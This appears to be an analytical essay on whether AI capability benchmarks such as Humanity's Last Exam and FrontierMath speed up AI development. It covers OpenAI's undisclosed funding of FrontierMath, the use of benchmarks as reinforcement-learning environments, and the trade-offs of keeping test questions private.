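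A defender replied that decision-makers benefit greatly from knowing how close AI is to helping with bioterrorism or automating AI research. But they were more comfortable with tests of malicious uses, which AI companies have little reason to compete on, and agreed that Humanity's Last Exam was more generic and therefore "much worse". This is close to Steiner's distinction, and it suggests that even supporters of capability benchmarks should be selective about them.

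The exam also measures calibration, which is closer to safety. Models have to state their confidence, and at launch every model tested had a calibration error above 70%, because the models were confident and nearly always wrong. A developer could greatly reduce that error without teaching the model any new facts, by getting it to report low confidence when it is guessing. But *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* points out that the main score is accuracy, which gives no credit for "I don't know". Like Autocast, the exam therefore includes a useful safety measurement that people competing for the main score can ignore. OpenAI and Google have both featured the exam in reports on their models.

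### FrontierMath and its funding

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, announced FrontierMath on 7 November 2024. Leading models solved less than 2% of its new, unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch gets most of its money from Open Philanthropy, according to Slashdot's *AI Benchmarking Organization Criticized for Waiting to Disclose Funding From OpenAI*, so many people assumed that FrontierMath was an independent warning system.

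On 20 December, OpenAI presented its new model o3 and said it had solved about 25% of the problems. A few hours earlier, Epoch had posted a fifth version of its paper, which thanked OpenAI for its support. The first four versions had not mentioned OpenAI. In January 2025, a contractor for Epoch with the username Meemi published *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong post complaining that many people who wrote problems had not known about OpenAI's support. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* adds that contributors had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and that most believed only Epoch would use them.

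Epoch AI explained the arrangement in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finishing, for which OpenAI would get only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI therefore had a demanding mathematics test in-house that its competitors didn't have.

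Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised under Meemi's post. He said the contract had stopped Epoch from revealing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. But Epoch later acknowledged that the contract had always allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying. It had told some of them, without naming the company, but many others didn't know that any AI company was involved.

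The press mostly asked whether o3's score was genuine. *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025), a newsletter for *Fortune*, quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus, who thought OpenAI had staged its presentation to look closer to human-level AI than it was. The Decoder quoted Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, who believed the score but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before testing o3 on the unfinished set.

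Under the capabilities-externalities test, the main concern is whether OpenAI could use the benchmark's problems to improve its models. A fake score matters less because it doesn't make any model more capable. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. One reader offered an even-money bet that OpenAI would refuse to put this in writing, and a contributor doubted that a written agreement would help much, since outsiders had no obvious way to check whether OpenAI was complying.

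Several readers saw a larger gap in the promise. A company can use a test to improve its models without training on its questions. Suppose a research team has 200 ideas for changing how a model learns. If it has the problems and solutions, it can train a small model to try each idea, score them all and develop the ten best ideas further. If Epoch keeps the problems and marks only finished models, the team might get a few scores a year, too late to help it choose between the ideas. In either case, the team could truthfully say that it never trained on the benchmark.

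Nat McAleese of OpenAI also denied that the benchmark had guided OpenAI's work on o1 or o3. The dates make this plausible, since work on the problems apparently started around September 2024 and OpenAI announced o3 that December. His denial doesn't cover later models. He also called hard, uncontaminated benchmarks incredibly valuable, and Meemi wondered what they could be valuable for besides marketing and guiding development.

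OpenAI's spending on FrontierMath counts against the assumption that companies gain nothing from a test made by outsiders, and it is harder to dismiss than either side's arguments. A LessWrong reader estimated from Epoch's job advertisements that the benchmark had cost between $400,000 and $2 million. OpenAI, which presumably had plenty of mathematics tests already, went on to commission even harder problems. The spending doesn't prove that OpenAI wanted the test for research, because a company about to launch a model might pay that much for an impressive and credible number to show investors.

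Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they start, and to disclose both publicly. An employee's best guess was that Epoch would keep its next benchmark, which would test how well AI systems use computers, entirely private if feasible, but the employee wouldn't commit Epoch to that. Disclosure lets mathematicians who worry about AI refuse to take part, but it doesn't change what a company can do with the problems other mathematicians write.

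One reader disliked the secrecy around FrontierMath but expected the benefit of informing the world to outweigh the harm from accelerating AI, partly because FrontierMath had no clear effect on how suddenly AI becomes very powerful, which the reader thought mattered more than when it does. An opponent agreed about suddenness but thought the harm from acceleration was too great. The opponent thought Epoch said little in public about the risks, so people would see the scores without learning why they should worry.

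### Rising scores and what caused them

Scores on both benchmarks have risen fast.

| Benchmark | Early best score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.3%, January 2025 | 55.5%, no earlier than July 2026 |
| FrontierMath | less than 2%, November 2024 | about 25%, December 2024 |

The 55.5% is the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in *All evaluations*, a ranking by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, is just behind it. The company's methods page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, now lists the exam among "legacy evaluations", and its main index uses a version called HLE-Diamond. The FrontierMath figures cover only the six weeks after the benchmark's announcement, and the second is OpenAI's own result for o3.

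Scores on both benchmarks would have risen even if no developer had looked at either, because models were improving at most things over the same months. The rise therefore doesn't show that the benchmarks worked as targets and sped up AI progress. Phan and colleagues predicted a rise at launch, before the exam could have influenced anybody, writing that models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025. The best score on 12 February 2026 was 48.4%, by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, so progress was slightly slower than they had thought possible.

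The organisers also made the early scores unusually low by filtering out questions that existing models answered correctly. Suppose two equally good models each answer 70 of 100 candidate questions correctly, and the organisers discard every question the first model gets right. The first model will score zero on the remaining 30. If the second model's mistakes are unrelated to the first's, it will get about 21 of the 30, or 70%, despite being no better. Real models tend to fail on the same questions, and the organisers filtered with several models, so the effect on the exam was surely smaller. Still, some of the rise from a very low first score probably reflects new models making different mistakes.

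Phan and colleagues kept correcting Humanity's Last Exam after its release. A model can't reliably match a wrong answer key, so corrections can also raise its score, even if the model hasn't improved.

A popular complaint about the exam also weakens the argument that it speeds up AI. According to a University of Sydney article (2026), developers are in effect cramming for the exam, which only makes AI better at that specific test. If so, the exam has wasted some of their time and made their scores misleading, but it hasn't made their models more capable in general. The exam speeds up AI most when gains on it carry over to other work, which is also when its scores are most informative.

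### What would show that a benchmark sped up AI

The best evidence would be developers' own records of how often they ran a benchmark while building a model, and whether they chose training data, a design or a half-trained version because of the result. Invoices would also help, for instance if they showed that a company bought thousands of new questions in the style of Humanity's Last Exam soon after a poor score. McAleese's denial was a claim about records of this kind, which outsiders could not check.

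Even good records would not show what the company would have done without the benchmark. If its researchers used FrontierMath to choose between two designs, another hard mathematics test might have led them to the same choice a week later, in which case FrontierMath would have saved them a week.

A comparison between skills could help to estimate how much publishing a benchmark speeds up progress on the skill it tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group secretly tests two similar skills for several years, then publishes a benchmark for one and keeps the other test private. Scores on both had been rising by 10 points a year. After publication, they rise by 18 points a year on the published skill and 16 on the other. AI progress evidently sped up overall, and the benchmark accounts for roughly two of the eight extra points. The group would have to choose at random which test to publish,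 because people tend to publish benchmarks for skills that are about to improve quickly, which would make the benchmarks seem to have more effect than they do.

Statements by developers are weaker evidence, but they can show what developers want a benchmark for. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) presents a Google DeepMind benchmark of 544 easy questions that models still sometimes get wrong. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related questions. Kelly and colleagues called for evaluations that let people "measure and raise" this reliability. They plainly expect a benchmark to help improve models as well as describe them, at least when the people who build it work for the company that makes the models.

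### From test to training material

A benchmark can also be used to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program marks each attempt, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The task and the marking program are called an *RL environment*. A benchmark already has both parts, since its questions can serve as the training tasks and its marking scheme can provide the reward. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, calls tests and RL environments "two sides of the same coin" and says that building a good test is most of the work of building an environment.

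Whether developers can use what a dataset contains is a more pressing question than it was in 2022. Even a set as small as the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam can matter, because a company that has the questions and a program to mark them can write or buy many more in the same format. A computer can check the exam's short answers, which keeps testing cheap and would also keep training cheap.

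How much a company gains depends on what its model learns. A LessWrong reader discussing the exam suggested that training on questions about quantum physics might make a model smarter in general, or only teach it physics trivia. Even in the second case, researchers could use the scores to find out which training methods work best, unless their models had memorised the public questions. Someone in Steiner's discussion recalled a related defence of one benchmark, that its tasks covered too little of a field to be much good for teaching it. The defence is reasonable for the tasks themselves, but weaker if companies use them as a pattern for new ones.

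A BlueDot Impact post proposes that safety researchers build tests of skills that would make the world safer, such as defending computer networks, speeding up vaccine development and inspecting the internals of other AI systems, in the hope that AI companies will train on them. It describes a business in which two people spend a month building about 100 problems and sell them to an AI company. The proposal applies Bostrom's principle to training data. If companies are going to train on whatever tests are available, safety researchers can at least supply tests for protective skills.

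As the post acknowledges, a skill labelled as a safety skill can also be useful for other work. The post classes better Python programming as a general capability, and better use of TransformerLens, a tool for studying language models' internals, as a safety skill. But TransformerLens is a Python tool. A model trained on hundreds of hard TransformerLens tasks might improve mainly at using the tool or mainly at programming, and finding out which would require measuring both. The post also advises benchmark builders to make their tests easy to find and run, and to work directly with companies. That is good advice for a test of vaccine development, but for a test of general research ability, following it increases the side effect that critics worry about.

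### Keeping questions private

The usual remedy is to withhold some or all of a benchmark, and how much it helps depends on what developers can still get.

| What a developer has | Can it train on the test? | Can it compare hundreds of designs? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Yes | Yes | The public part of Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI's access to most of FrontierMath |
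| Questions only | Only after working out the answers | Only after working out the answers | OpenAI's access to the other 50 FrontierMath problems |
| One score per finished model | No | No | A private benchmark that its builder runs |

Both organisations withheld questions mainly to protect their measurements. Scale AI keeps a private set of questions for Humanity's Last Exam to check whether models have overfitted to the public ones, meaning that they do better on those than on new questions of the same kind. If a model scored 50% on the public questions and 30% on the private ones, about 20 points of its public score would come from having seen the questions or close copies. If it scored 50% on both, its public score would be genuine. But the private set wouldn't show whether the developer had used the public questions to find better training methods, because those methods would raise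 both scores. Epoch's 50 problems have the same limitation.

To slow developers down, an evaluator would have to keep the whole benchmark private and score only finished models, which is roughly what the Epoch employee hoped for with the computer-use benchmark. The questions could still leak, because testing a company's model normally means sending them to the company's servers, where the company could keep a copy. Some companies offer a service that stores nothing. In the discussion of FrontierMath, a commenter who had once called such copying quite unlikely later considered it only somewhat unlikely.

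Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Phan and colleagues invited public comments on their questions after release, and Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Results* describes a bounty for reporting serious errors, which ran until 21 March 2025. An early version of the exam had 2,700 questions and the final one has 2,500. A builder who keeps the questions secret has to pay for all the checking, and outsiders have to trust that it was done well. One compromise is to publish a sample, as Google DeepMind did with about a fifth of *Humanity's First Exam*. Outsiders can then judge the style and quality of the questions, and other companies can't train on the rest, although Google DeepMind still has all of them.
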